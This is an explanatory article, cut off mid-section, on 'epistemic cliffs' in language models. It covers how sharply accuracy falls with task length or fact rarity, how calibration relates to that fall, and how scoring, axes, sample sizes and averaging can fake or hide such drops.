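# Epistemic cliffs: sharp drops in language-model reliability and how they are detected

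## What is meant by an epistemic cliff

An epistemic cliff is a sharp drop in how often a language model answers correctly, caused by a small change in the request. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are usually accurate on easy instances of a task and inaccurate on hard ones. Their accuracy can fall gradually or abruptly as the task gets harder. When it falls abruptly, a user who has seen only easy instances has little warning that the model is much less reliable on slightly harder ones.

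Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured a clear case of an epistemic cliff. They gave a model a string of identical letters separated by commas and asked it to reply with the number of letters as a single integer. They started with one letter and added one at a time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned the exact number at nearly every length up to 317. In five repeat scans around that length, pooled accuracy fell from 80% at 313 letters to 20% by 345. These strings were far shorter than the model's input limit of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), so that limit doesn't explain the drop. Wrong answers can also look plausible. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which began to miscount at a slightly greater length, was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past that point.

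"Epistemic cliff" is not an established technical term and has no agreed definition, but researchers describe parts of the phenomenon under other names. The most settled of these is the *knowledge boundary*, the division between questions a model can reliably answer from what it has learned and those it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, places a fact inside the boundary if the model gives the right answer with a probability above a chosen threshold. It also separates facts that meet this threshold under every phrasing tried from those that meet it under only some. A model can have a knowledge boundary even if its accuracy declines gradually, so the boundary is not necessarily a cliff.

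The term *accuracy cliff* is closer in meaning to epistemic cliff. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, use it for the length at which accuracy collapses on repetitive work such as adding long numbers. *Reasoning collapse* is used more loosely. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a collapse to near-zero accuracy on puzzles beyond a level of complexity that differs between models, and *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term the same way. But *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for a single chain of reasoning that silently goes wrong, and *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) uses it for output that degenerates into repetition or a jumble of languages. A *cliff token*, from *Cliff Tokens* (2026),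 is a single generated token after which the chance of reaching the right result drops by more than sampling noise explains. It also occurs within one answer, whereas an epistemic cliff can be seen only across many questions.

### Prediction, confidence and abstention

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer *y* of *T* tokens to a question *q* is therefore a product:

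$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of only about 60%. Researchers therefore often take the *T*-th root of an answer's probability, where *T* is the number of tokens, before comparing answers of different lengths.

This probability is one candidate for the model's *confidence*, meaning any number that someone treats as the model's probability of being right. But it can be low for reasons unrelated to whether the model is right. The Kempner Institute's *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* gives the example of a model that writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" while assigning a 5% probability to "lakes". The other 95% may be on words like "landscapes" or "cities", in which case the 5% reflects the many ways to finish the sentence, not doubt about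 whether Sweden has beautiful lakes.

Confidence can also be a percentage that the model states when asked, or the agreement among its answers to the same question put several times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for a person's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, while the true date is in autumn. Each reply alone looks like knowledge, but the disagreement among them shows that the model didn't know the date. Token probability, stated percentage and agreement need not match, and studies differ on which is most reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that their ranking can change with the method of measurement, even for the same answers.

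*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct. A reliability diagram, the usual way to show calibration, groups answers by confidence and plots the accuracy of each group. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

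The word "epistemic" comes from a distinction between two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is inherent in the question. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, which nobody can predict better than 50% of the time, however much they read. *Epistemic* uncertainty is due to what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, partly because theorists measure epistemic uncertainty in different ways. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Theorists who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree say it is at its maximum here, while those who count the remaining hypotheses say it is close to its minimum.

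The counting test is similarly hard to classify. The string fully determines the answer, and no fact is missing. Yet if the limit lay in the model's architecture, one school would classify the uncertainty as aleatoric because more data would not remove it. "Epistemic" in "epistemic cliff" is therefore best read broadly, to mean whether one can rely on the answer, whatever the cause of the failure.

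A model can also decline to answer, which is called *abstention*. The term covers a plain "I don't know", and *Know Your Limits* (2024) extends it to partial forms, in which the model gives a disclaimer and then answers anyway. Many systems abstain whenever their confidence drops below a set *cut-off*. The share of questions a system still answers is its *coverage*.

### A definition one can test

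The working definition is this: an epistemic cliff is a fall in the probability of a correct answer that takes up only a narrow stretch of some ordered variable *x*. The variable might be the rarity of a subject or the length of a task, with larger values meaning harder questions. Accuracy *a(x)* is a probability because the same model, given the same string, may count it correctly once and wrongly the next time. A convenient curve for it is the logistic:

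$$a(x) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + \exp\left((x - x_0)/s\right)}$$

*U* is the accuracy on easy questions and *L* is the floor on hard ones, which is 25% for blind guessing among four options. The edge *x*₀ is the point where accuracy has fallen halfway from *U* to *L*, and *s* sets how gradual the fall is. One tenth of the fall has happened by *x*₀ − *s* ln 9, and nine tenths by *x*₀ + *s* ln 9. The *transition width* is the distance between those points, 2*s* ln 9 or about 4.4*s*.

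With *s* = 2 the width is about 9, and with *s* = 15 it is about 66. If the edge is at 100 and accuracy falls from 100% to zero, a model on the steep curve (*s* = 2) is right 99% of the time at 90 and less than 1% of the time at 110. On the shallow curve (*s* = 15), it is right 66% of the time at 90 and 34% of the time at 110, which is too gradual a decline to call a cliff.

Dai and Fan's main fit assumes two constant accuracies with a jump between them. This locates the edge well but doesn't estimate the width of the transition, which they acknowledge is needed to support a claim about abruptness. Their pooled rescans allow a rough estimate of the width if the curve is logistic and runs from near 100% to near zero. Claude Fable 5 falls from 80% to 20% over 32 letters, which implies a transition width of about 51 letters, a sixth of the distance from zero to its edge. The width is about 17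 letters for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose edge is at 208, and about 65 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose edge is at 96. The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to call a cliff. No natural threshold separates a cliff from a slope, so reports of a cliff should give both its edge and its width.

The logistic curve is used for convenience. Hou and colleagues fitted it and three other curves to 19 sets of results, and the logistic curve was not the best fit for most of them. Still, the four curves typically agreed on the position of the edge to within 6%. A drop can also be an artefact of how the answers are scored, which changing the curve cannot correct.

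### Three variables that are easy to confuse

Familiarity, length and confidence can each serve as *x*, and a model may have a cliff along one and none along another. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites a question about which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The question is one line long and needs no reasoning, but it is hard because few texts mention the answer. A string of 400 letters, by contrast, contains nothing unfamiliar and is hard only because of its length.

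The effect of length depends on the task and on the surface form of the input. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can keep track of a situation that changes step by step. The leading models did well on the simpler kinds of change but fell to chance on the harder kinds once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. In a letter-counting task, Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when the letters were separated by commas but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

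To find a cliff along one variable, an experimenter has to hold the others fixed and measure accuracy at many points. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) reports a "complexity cliff" because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 99% on a simple energy contract and far worse on a logistics contract with 76 decision states. The drop is real, but the contracts differ in several ways and the comparison includes none of intermediate complexity, so it can't show whether accuracy fell abruptly or gradually.

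Confidence behaves differently from the other two, because calibration fixes the shape of the curve. If a model's confidence at every length equals its true accuracy at that length, the answers it gives with 70% confidence come from lengths at which it is right 70% of the time. So 70% of those answers are right, and the same holds for any other figure. Accuracy plotted against confidence is therefore a straight diagonal, whatever the value of *s*. The fall from 90% to 10% is spread over four fifths of the confidence scale, so there is no cliff. Plotted against length, the same model's accuracy may still drop from 99% to under 1% in twenty steps. On the confidence scale, this steepness appears only as a shortage of middling values. With *s* = 2, about nine lengths get a confidence between 10% and 90%.

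Good calibration over a whole test does not guarantee that a model's confidence changes at the edge of a cliff. Yona and colleagues point out that a model which gives 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated even though its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. On a counting test where 60% of the strings are short enough for it to count correctly, such a model would get the short ones right and the long ones wrong, with 60% confidence in every answer. For confidence to follow accuracy, the two must match at each value of *x*, which is a stronger requirement than calibration over the whole test.

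### Four cases

Accuracy can fall abruptly or gradually, and confidence can follow it down or stay where it was.

| | Confidence follows | Confidence stays high |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy falls abruptly** | Sound answers give way to doubt or abstention within a few steps | Sound answers give way to wrong ones in the same tone |
| **Accuracy falls gradually** | Expressed doubt grows along with the error rate | Errors become steadily more common, with no sign of it in the answers |

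The counting result for Claude Fable 5 belongs in the upper row, but the experiment doesn't show which column it belongs in, because the prompt allowed only an integer as a reply.

If a model's confidence falls with its accuracy, a cliff does little harm and may even be better than a gradual decline. For example, suppose two models follow the two curves with their edge at 100, receive one question at each whole value of *x*, and abstain below 70% confidence. The steep model answers questions up to 98, with less than one expected error. The shallow model has to stop at 87, with about five expected errors.

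A drop in reliability is dangerous when the model's confidence stays steady, because users lose the cue that would have prompted them to check the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a model that admits it has no reliable information on a drug interaction is safer than one that invents a dose with 80% confidence.

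An abrupt drop makes this worse, particularly for a careful user. The steep and shallow curves each produce about 100 errors over values from 1 to 199, but at different points in the range. A user who works upward from 1 and checks every answer will have found ten or eleven mistakes by 100 on the shallow curve, but only one or two on the steep one. On the steep curve, the model's good record up to that point is accurate but doesn't predict how it will do on the next twenty questions. For a user who never checks, the shallow curve is worse before the edge, because by then it has produced ten or so errors among mostly correct answers.

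## Telling a real drop from an effect of measurement

The shape of an accuracy curve depends on the model and on how the experimenter scored the answers, spaced the axis and grouped the questions. Each of these choices can make a gradual decline look like a cliff. Averaging can also hide many cliffs within a curve that appears to fall gradually.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A small decline in per-step accuracy can cause a large drop in the score for whole tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an answer counts as right only if every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a right answer is the per-step accuracy raised to the power of 100. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right then gets 90% of tasks right. At 99% per step it gets 37% of tasks right, and at 98% only 13%.

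*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares this kind of scoring to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, but because the hurdle's height is fixed, the share of jumps that clear it goes from almost none to almost all within a short period.

All-or-nothing scoring can produce a steep curve or a gradual one, depending on what the horizontal axis measures. In the example above, the task stayed at 100 steps and per-step accuracy changed. If per-step accuracy instead stays at 99% and the task gets longer, the success rate falls gradually, from 90% at about 10 steps to 10% at about 229. All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't produce a cliff along task length unless the error rate per step also grows with length.

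### The dispute over emergent abilities

The objection that a metric can create a jump comes from a debate about what happens as models get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, performance stayed near zero through several model sizes and then shot up. Some researchers likened this to water freezing, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*

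In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Their argument starts from the observation that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, usually falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable numbers inside the model) grows. If it falls as a power law, the probability of getting one token right is

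$$p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \quad \alpha < 0$$

where *c* and *α* are constants. If a right answer needs *L* correct tokens, accuracy is roughly *p*(*N*)^*L*, while the expected number of wrong tokens is roughly *L*(1 − *p*(*N*)). For long answers the accuracy curve stays near zero and then rises steeply. The count of wrong tokens changes smoothly, even though it describes the same outputs.

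They first tested this by having four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the models seemed to gain the ability to produce four- and five-digit results suddenly. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. They also wrote more test questions, because very low accuracy can look like zero on a small test. On the larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance.

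They next looked at published claims about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under one of two metrics, either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models showed under the multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. Finally, the researchers produced a jump on purpose, using a family of image-reconstruction networks whose error shrank smoothly with size. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off, the networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly.

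These experiments show that the choice of metric can create a jump and probably created many of the published ones, but not that it created all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

One reply to the objection is that exact match is often the right measure. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Likewise, a fall from 90% to 13%, whatever its cause, badly affects someone who needs all 100 steps to be right. But the cause still matters for prediction. If steps are independent, a developer who measures per-step accuracy at 99.5% can calculate, before running any 100-step tasks, that about 61% of them will succeed. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures predict exact-match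 scores this well in practice.

The other reply is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with their training loss. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The threshold was the same with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability of the right option. This is good evidence of a real bend in the curve, but not of a cliff, because accuracy climbed gradually once the loss fell below the threshold.

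*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of abrupt change. The researchers trained small models hundreds of times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into successful and failing clusters. The split remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They found a similar split on MMLU among 80 partly retrained copies of a small Qwen model. Yet the share of successful runs grew gradually with model size. Someone who trains only one model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump at a size determined partly by chance.

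All of these studies vary the model and keep the questions fixed, whereas an epistemic cliff appears when the model is fixed and the questions get harder. The arithmetic of scoring is the same in both cases, so measurement effects are a concern for cliffs too. The evidence that some jumps are real is harder to apply to cliffs, so a claimed cliff needs its own test with a second metric.

### Axes and sample sizes

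A logarithmic axis can change how steep a drop looks because it gives equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 100 to 1,000 is the same as from 10,000 to 100,000. Suppose a test runs from 1 to 100,000 tokens. If accuracy collapses between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, the fall takes up half of a linear axis but only 6% of a logarithmic one. If it collapses between 100 and 1,000 tokens, the fall takes up less than 1% of the linear axis but a fifth of the logarithmic one.

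Neither axis is correct in general. Wei defends the logarithmic axis for model size because developers scale models by multiples. Google's PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A linear axis is more informative for a user who adds one page at a time to a prompt. Changing the axis cannot remove a jump between two adjacent values, but few experiments measure values that close together.

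Small samples can also produce false cliffs. Suppose a tester puts 20 questions in each difficulty group, and a model gets 13 right in one group and 7 in the next. Accuracy has apparently dropped from 65% to 35%. But when true accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20}\right)} \approx 0.158$$

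or about 16 points. The gap would have to exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 31 points, to be significant at the 5% level, so a 30-point drop is not. For a 10-point drop to pass the same test, each group would need about 190 questions.

The problem gets worse if the tester searches for the largest gap. Ten groups have nine gaps between neighbours, and even if true accuracy were 50% in every group, at least one gap would have a roughly 30% chance of passing the test. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same concern about BIG-Bench, whose tasks, metrics and model families give tens of thousands of combinations to search for a jump.

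When a model answers consistently, a tester learns more by adding new questions than by repeating the same ones. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 2,336 exam and competition questions four times each. The model was always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. With a model this consistent, five runs of the same 20 questions give little more information about a difficulty level than one run does.

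Repetition is still worthwhile, partly because four tries can miss mild instability. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has an 81% chance of getting it right on all four tries. Models also differ in how stable their answers are. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unstable results on data-science tasks from four older OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and concludes that a single run is an unreliable basis for judging a model.

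### Averages that hide a drop

Suppose a tester puts more and more irrelevant text in front of 100 questions. The model answers each question correctly up to some length of added text and wrongly beyond it. It starts failing the first question at 1,000 words, the second at 2,000, and so on up to 100,000. Average accuracy then falls steadily, by one percentage point per thousand words, even though the model's accuracy on each question drops all at once.

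If each question has its own threshold, average accuracy at *x* is the share of questions whose threshold lies above *x*. The average curve describes how the thresholds are spread out and contains almost no information about how steep each fall is. The steep logistic curve from the previous section, with *s* = 2, has a transition width of about 9. If many questions follow that curve but their thresholds are scattered around 100 in a logistic distribution with a scale of 15, the average has a width of about 66. The average for a set of questions that all follow the shallow curve, with *s* = 15, has the same width, so a tester could not tell the two sets apart from the averages alone.

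Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's warning that an average learning curve can come from an infinite variety of individual curves. When participants discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average performance rises gradually. *Slow or sudden* makes the same point about laboratory animals, many of which go from novice to expert quickly.

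The best example from language models is a study of training, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026). Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on each token of a fixed set of texts. The loss on a single token typically stayed flat, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drops came at different times for different tokens, and the average loss followed a smooth power law. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have created these drops. The finding fits a theory proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), that a model learns discrete skills one after another and their sum looks smooth.

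Wang and colleagues recovered the hidden shape by shifting each token's curve so that the drops lined up before averaging. A tester could do the same with questions if each one came in many versions, from easy to hard. Most benchmarks have only one version of each question, so their averages can't rule out cliffs in individual questions.

Pooling different types of question can also create a drop that doesn't occur within any single type. Suppose a model gets 95% of arithmetic questions and 40% of legal questions right, whatever their length. If the short questions are 90% arithmetic and 10% legal, and the long ones are 10% arithmetic and 90% legal, overall accuracy falls from about 90% on short questions to about 46% on long ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns of this effect and recommends checking that an apparent threshold remains after splitting the questions by type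 and changing the prompt.

### A phase transition withdrawn

A small benchmark published online in 2026 was first described in stronger terms than its fitted curve supported. It tested how often seven models went along with false statements backed by invented authorities of increasing strength. Compliance rose along a logistic curve as the authority got stronger, and the curve's midpoint ranged from 0.68 for Llama 4 Scout to 2.11 for Llama 3.3 70B. The author at first called the result a phase transition, like a magnet losing its magnetism when heated. After a commenter objected that this only compared one S-shaped curve with another, the author agreed and withdrew the comparison as a rhetorical analogy, but still claimed that the change was sharp.

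The midpoints are useful because they rank the models by how much false authority it takes to sway them. The claim that the transitions are sharp needs more support. Every logistic curve has a midpoint, however shallow the curve, and the author's summary of results gives each model's midpoint but not its transition width.

### How long a measured edge lasts

Even a good measurement of a drop may soon be out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect across release dates and counted the finding as expired if the fitted effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. They found that 44% had expired, another 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% had become stronger. In one of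 the original studies, from 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied were fake. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invent any.

The expired findings include failures at counting letters and at finding facts in the middle of long texts. Yet Dai and Fan still found a sharp limit on counting in 2026, at a few hundred letters. So when a finding about short inputs expires, the cliff may have moved beyond the lengths originally tested rather than disappeared.

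The delay before publication adds to the problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, most of them journal articles, and found that the median model was 474 days old at publication. It may also be impossible to recheck an old result. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it named were unavailable within about three months of the original measurements.

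The measured location of a cliff applies to one model at one date. It may hold steady over shorter periods. NinjaHawk tested Claude Opus 5.5 daily on 78 borderline questions and detected no significant change in a month. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends that authors name the tested system and date the claim. It points out that a phrase like "large language models achieve 68%" turns one measurement into a statement about a changing population.

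### A checklist for a claimed cliff

Four checks cover most of the ways in which measurement can mislead. The counting test from the previous section shows how they work.

1. Score the same answers with another metric, preferably one that gives partial credit. If the drop becomes a slope, the original scoring may have produced it. In the counting test, most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors past its edge were exactly 100 short. A miscount that grew slowly with length would have produced errors of one or two first, so the exact-match rule did not create this drop.

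2. Redraw the curve on another axis. By the rough estimate given earlier, Claude Fable 5's accuracy falls from 90% to 10% between about 304 and 354 letters. That is 5% of a linear axis from 0 to 1,000 and about 2% of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000, so the fall is narrow on both.

3. Collect enough samples, and test the steepest gap again with fresh data, because noise may have helped to make it the steepest. Dai and Fan did rescan the region around the edge. Five scans yield few replies at any one length, so the evidence for the drop lies mainly in the contrast between a nearly perfect record over some 300 shorter lengths and repeated failures beyond them.

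4. Fit a smooth rival curve to the same data. A natural rival for counting is a constant chance of error per letter. If Claude Fable 5 followed it, an accuracy of 80% at 313 letters would imply 78% at 345, and the measured figure was 20%. That rival fails badly. A logistic curve whose width is free to vary is harder to beat, and if it fits as well as an instantaneous jump does, the data support a drop of that width and nothing sharper.

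## How accuracy falls as facts become rarer

Language models answer questions about well-known subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones. The decline is gradual when averaged over many facts, but controlled training experiments suggest that it can be abrupt for facts of a single kind. Recent tests complicate both findings, because many failures on rare subjects involve facts that the model has stored but cannot retrieve.

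### The average decline

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured a fact's rarity by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy therefore fell gradually rather than sharply, by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold decrease in the number of documents.

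Rarity itself seems to cause the errors. When Kandpal and colleagues retrained a smaller model without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions, it did much worse on questions that had previously had many documents. The rare questions are not simply harder, since people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. However, the document count is rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, only about 60% contained anything relevant to the question, and such noise would blur any sharp threshold.

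*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) describes the decline as sharp, but its figure doesn't support this. The caption gives accuracy as above 95% for subjects with more than 100,000 Wikipedia views a day and below 40% for those with fewer than 100. The fall therefore extends over a thousandfold range of popularity. If the fall is even on a logarithmic axis, accuracy drops by about 18 points for each tenfold decrease in views. On a linear axis, the same curve would look like a cliff, with half of the fall in the lowest 3% of the range.

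The numbers are also doubtful. The main text sets the limit for rare subjects at 10 views a day instead of 100, and credits the result, for OpenAI's GPT-4, to Kandpal and colleagues, who didn't test GPT-4 and counted documents rather than page views. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) did test GPT-4 and found that its accuracy declined from the most popular subjects to the least popular, but on general-knowledge questions its accuracy was only 48% even for the most popular group.

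### Competition from better-known facts

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a gradual change under tighter control. They studied pairs of facts that share most of their wording, one common in the training data and the other rare. They looked for an error they call overshadowing, in which a model answers the rare fact's question with the common fact's answer. In their example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", as if the word "singer" were missing.

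Suppose the training data contains *m* statements of the common kind and *n* of the rare kind. The relative popularity is *P* = *m*/*n*. The relative hallucination rate *R* is the probability of the common answer to the rare question, divided by the probability of the common answer to its own question. The law is

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where *α* and *P*<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of *P* adds the same amount to the error rate, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 has the same effect as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Two more laws of the same form cover model size and the length of the whole prompt relative to the part that distinguishes the rare fact. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", that part is one word out of seven, which gives a relative length of 7.

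To test the law, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, with *P* set to six values between 2 and 100 and the other variables held constant. They then used the fitted curves to predict the error rates of other models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, after further training on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate, which is good evidence that the error rate rises gradually over this range of *P*. The law can't hold for every *P*, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis would eventually exceed the maximum possible error rate.

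The law also describes a different kind of rarity from the one Kandpal and colleagues measured. *P* compares how often a fact and a competing fact appear, so a model can still replace a fact that appears 10,000 times with one that appears a million times. This difference may help explain why larger models had higher error rates in these experiments, even though they generally answer more questions about rare subjects correctly.

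If popular facts displace rare ones, wrong answers should tend to name well-known things. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* with questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a person or place. About 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were more popular than the right answer, depending on the type of question.

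The lower end of this range is not evidence of a bias, because about half of the wrong answers would have been more popular than the correct ones if ChatGPT had drawn them at random from the same pool. The size of the effect also varied by type of question. For birthplaces, where ChatGPT was least accurate, the median wrong answer had 186 language editions, while the median correct answer to the same questions had 75. For songs the gap was small, with medians of 39 for wrong answers and 31.5 for correct ones. For films it was reversed, with medians of 5 for wrong answers and 21 for correct ones.

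Ni and colleagues also found that popularity can raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. When ChatGPT gave wrong answers about films and songs, its average token probability was higher if more Wikipedia articles mentioned both the subject and the wrong answer. After controlling for other measures of popularity, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for birthplaces. Where this effect is strong, confidence may stay high while accuracy falls.

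### Thresholds in training

The best evidence of abrupt change comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They counted a fact as memorised if the model gave the exact ending to a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

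When Gu and colleagues fixed the biographies' share of the training data and varied the model's size, small models memorised almost nothing, but above a critical size accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. Accuracy also rose sharply when they fixed the model's size and varied the share of biographies. For a model with 410 million parameters, it went from near zero to 80% as the share rose from 30% to 40%. Below the critical share, longer training barely helped. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 20% of the data, even though it was trained on each one about 3,000 times.

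These jumps also appeared in the models' loss on the biographies, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain them. The transition can be narrow. In one experiment, the researchers discarded some of the biographies at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often. Accuracy was about 40% when they kept 56.25% of the biographies, but near zero when they kept 62.5%, which made each biography only 10% less frequent.

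Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most. Let *M* be the capacity, *r* the share of biographies in the data, and *p* the frequency of each fact within that share. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as *C* + *AM*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *A*, *C* and *α* are constants, then one more unit of capacity spent on web text reduces the total loss by

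$$(1-r)\,A\,\alpha\,M^{-\alpha-1}$$

A unit spent on the facts reduces it by *rp*. While the model is small, web text gives the larger return and takes all the capacity. As the model grows, the return on web text diminishes, and once it drops below *rp*, the facts become worth storing. All the facts have the same frequency, so they all reach this point together. When *r* is small, the frequency that a fact needs is approximately

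$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

In a test of this formula, the fitted exponent was 1.152, compared with a predicted 1.283. With the fitted value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Like the studies of emergent abilities, most of these experiments compare different models. The closest to a test within a single model is by Gu and colleagues, who divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies and trained each model on all of them. They looked for the frequency at which a model's accuracy first dropped below 80%. For published models, they used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and looked for the popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, at which accuracy first dropped below 60%. They report how these frequency and popularity thresholds change with model size, but not how quickly accuracy falls around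 them.

Accuracy on individual facts can drop sharply even though the average falls gradually, because the facts may have thresholds at different frequencies. Gu and colleagues point out that real data contains many kinds of knowledge, which a model may learn at different frequencies, so a mixed set of questions may show no clear transition. For example, BLOOM's results would follow if about 10% of the questions had their threshold in each tenfold range of document counts.

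The overshadowing results are harder to explain this way. Zhang and colleagues built all their synthetic pairs by the same recipe, so any thresholds should lie close together and produce a visible jump. But their synthetic training data included no web text, and under the limited-capacity explanation, competition with web text creates the threshold. Both sets of results may therefore be correct for the conditions tested.

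### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

The capacity explanation is about whether a model stores a fact at all. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested storage separately from recall in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They built a benchmark called WikiProfile, with ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and tested 13 models on it.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist", and either asked it to continue or added a direct question. To test recall, they left out the article and asked for the bassist's name and for the band Paterson had helped to form, each in two phrasings. They also asked these four recall questions in multiple-choice form.

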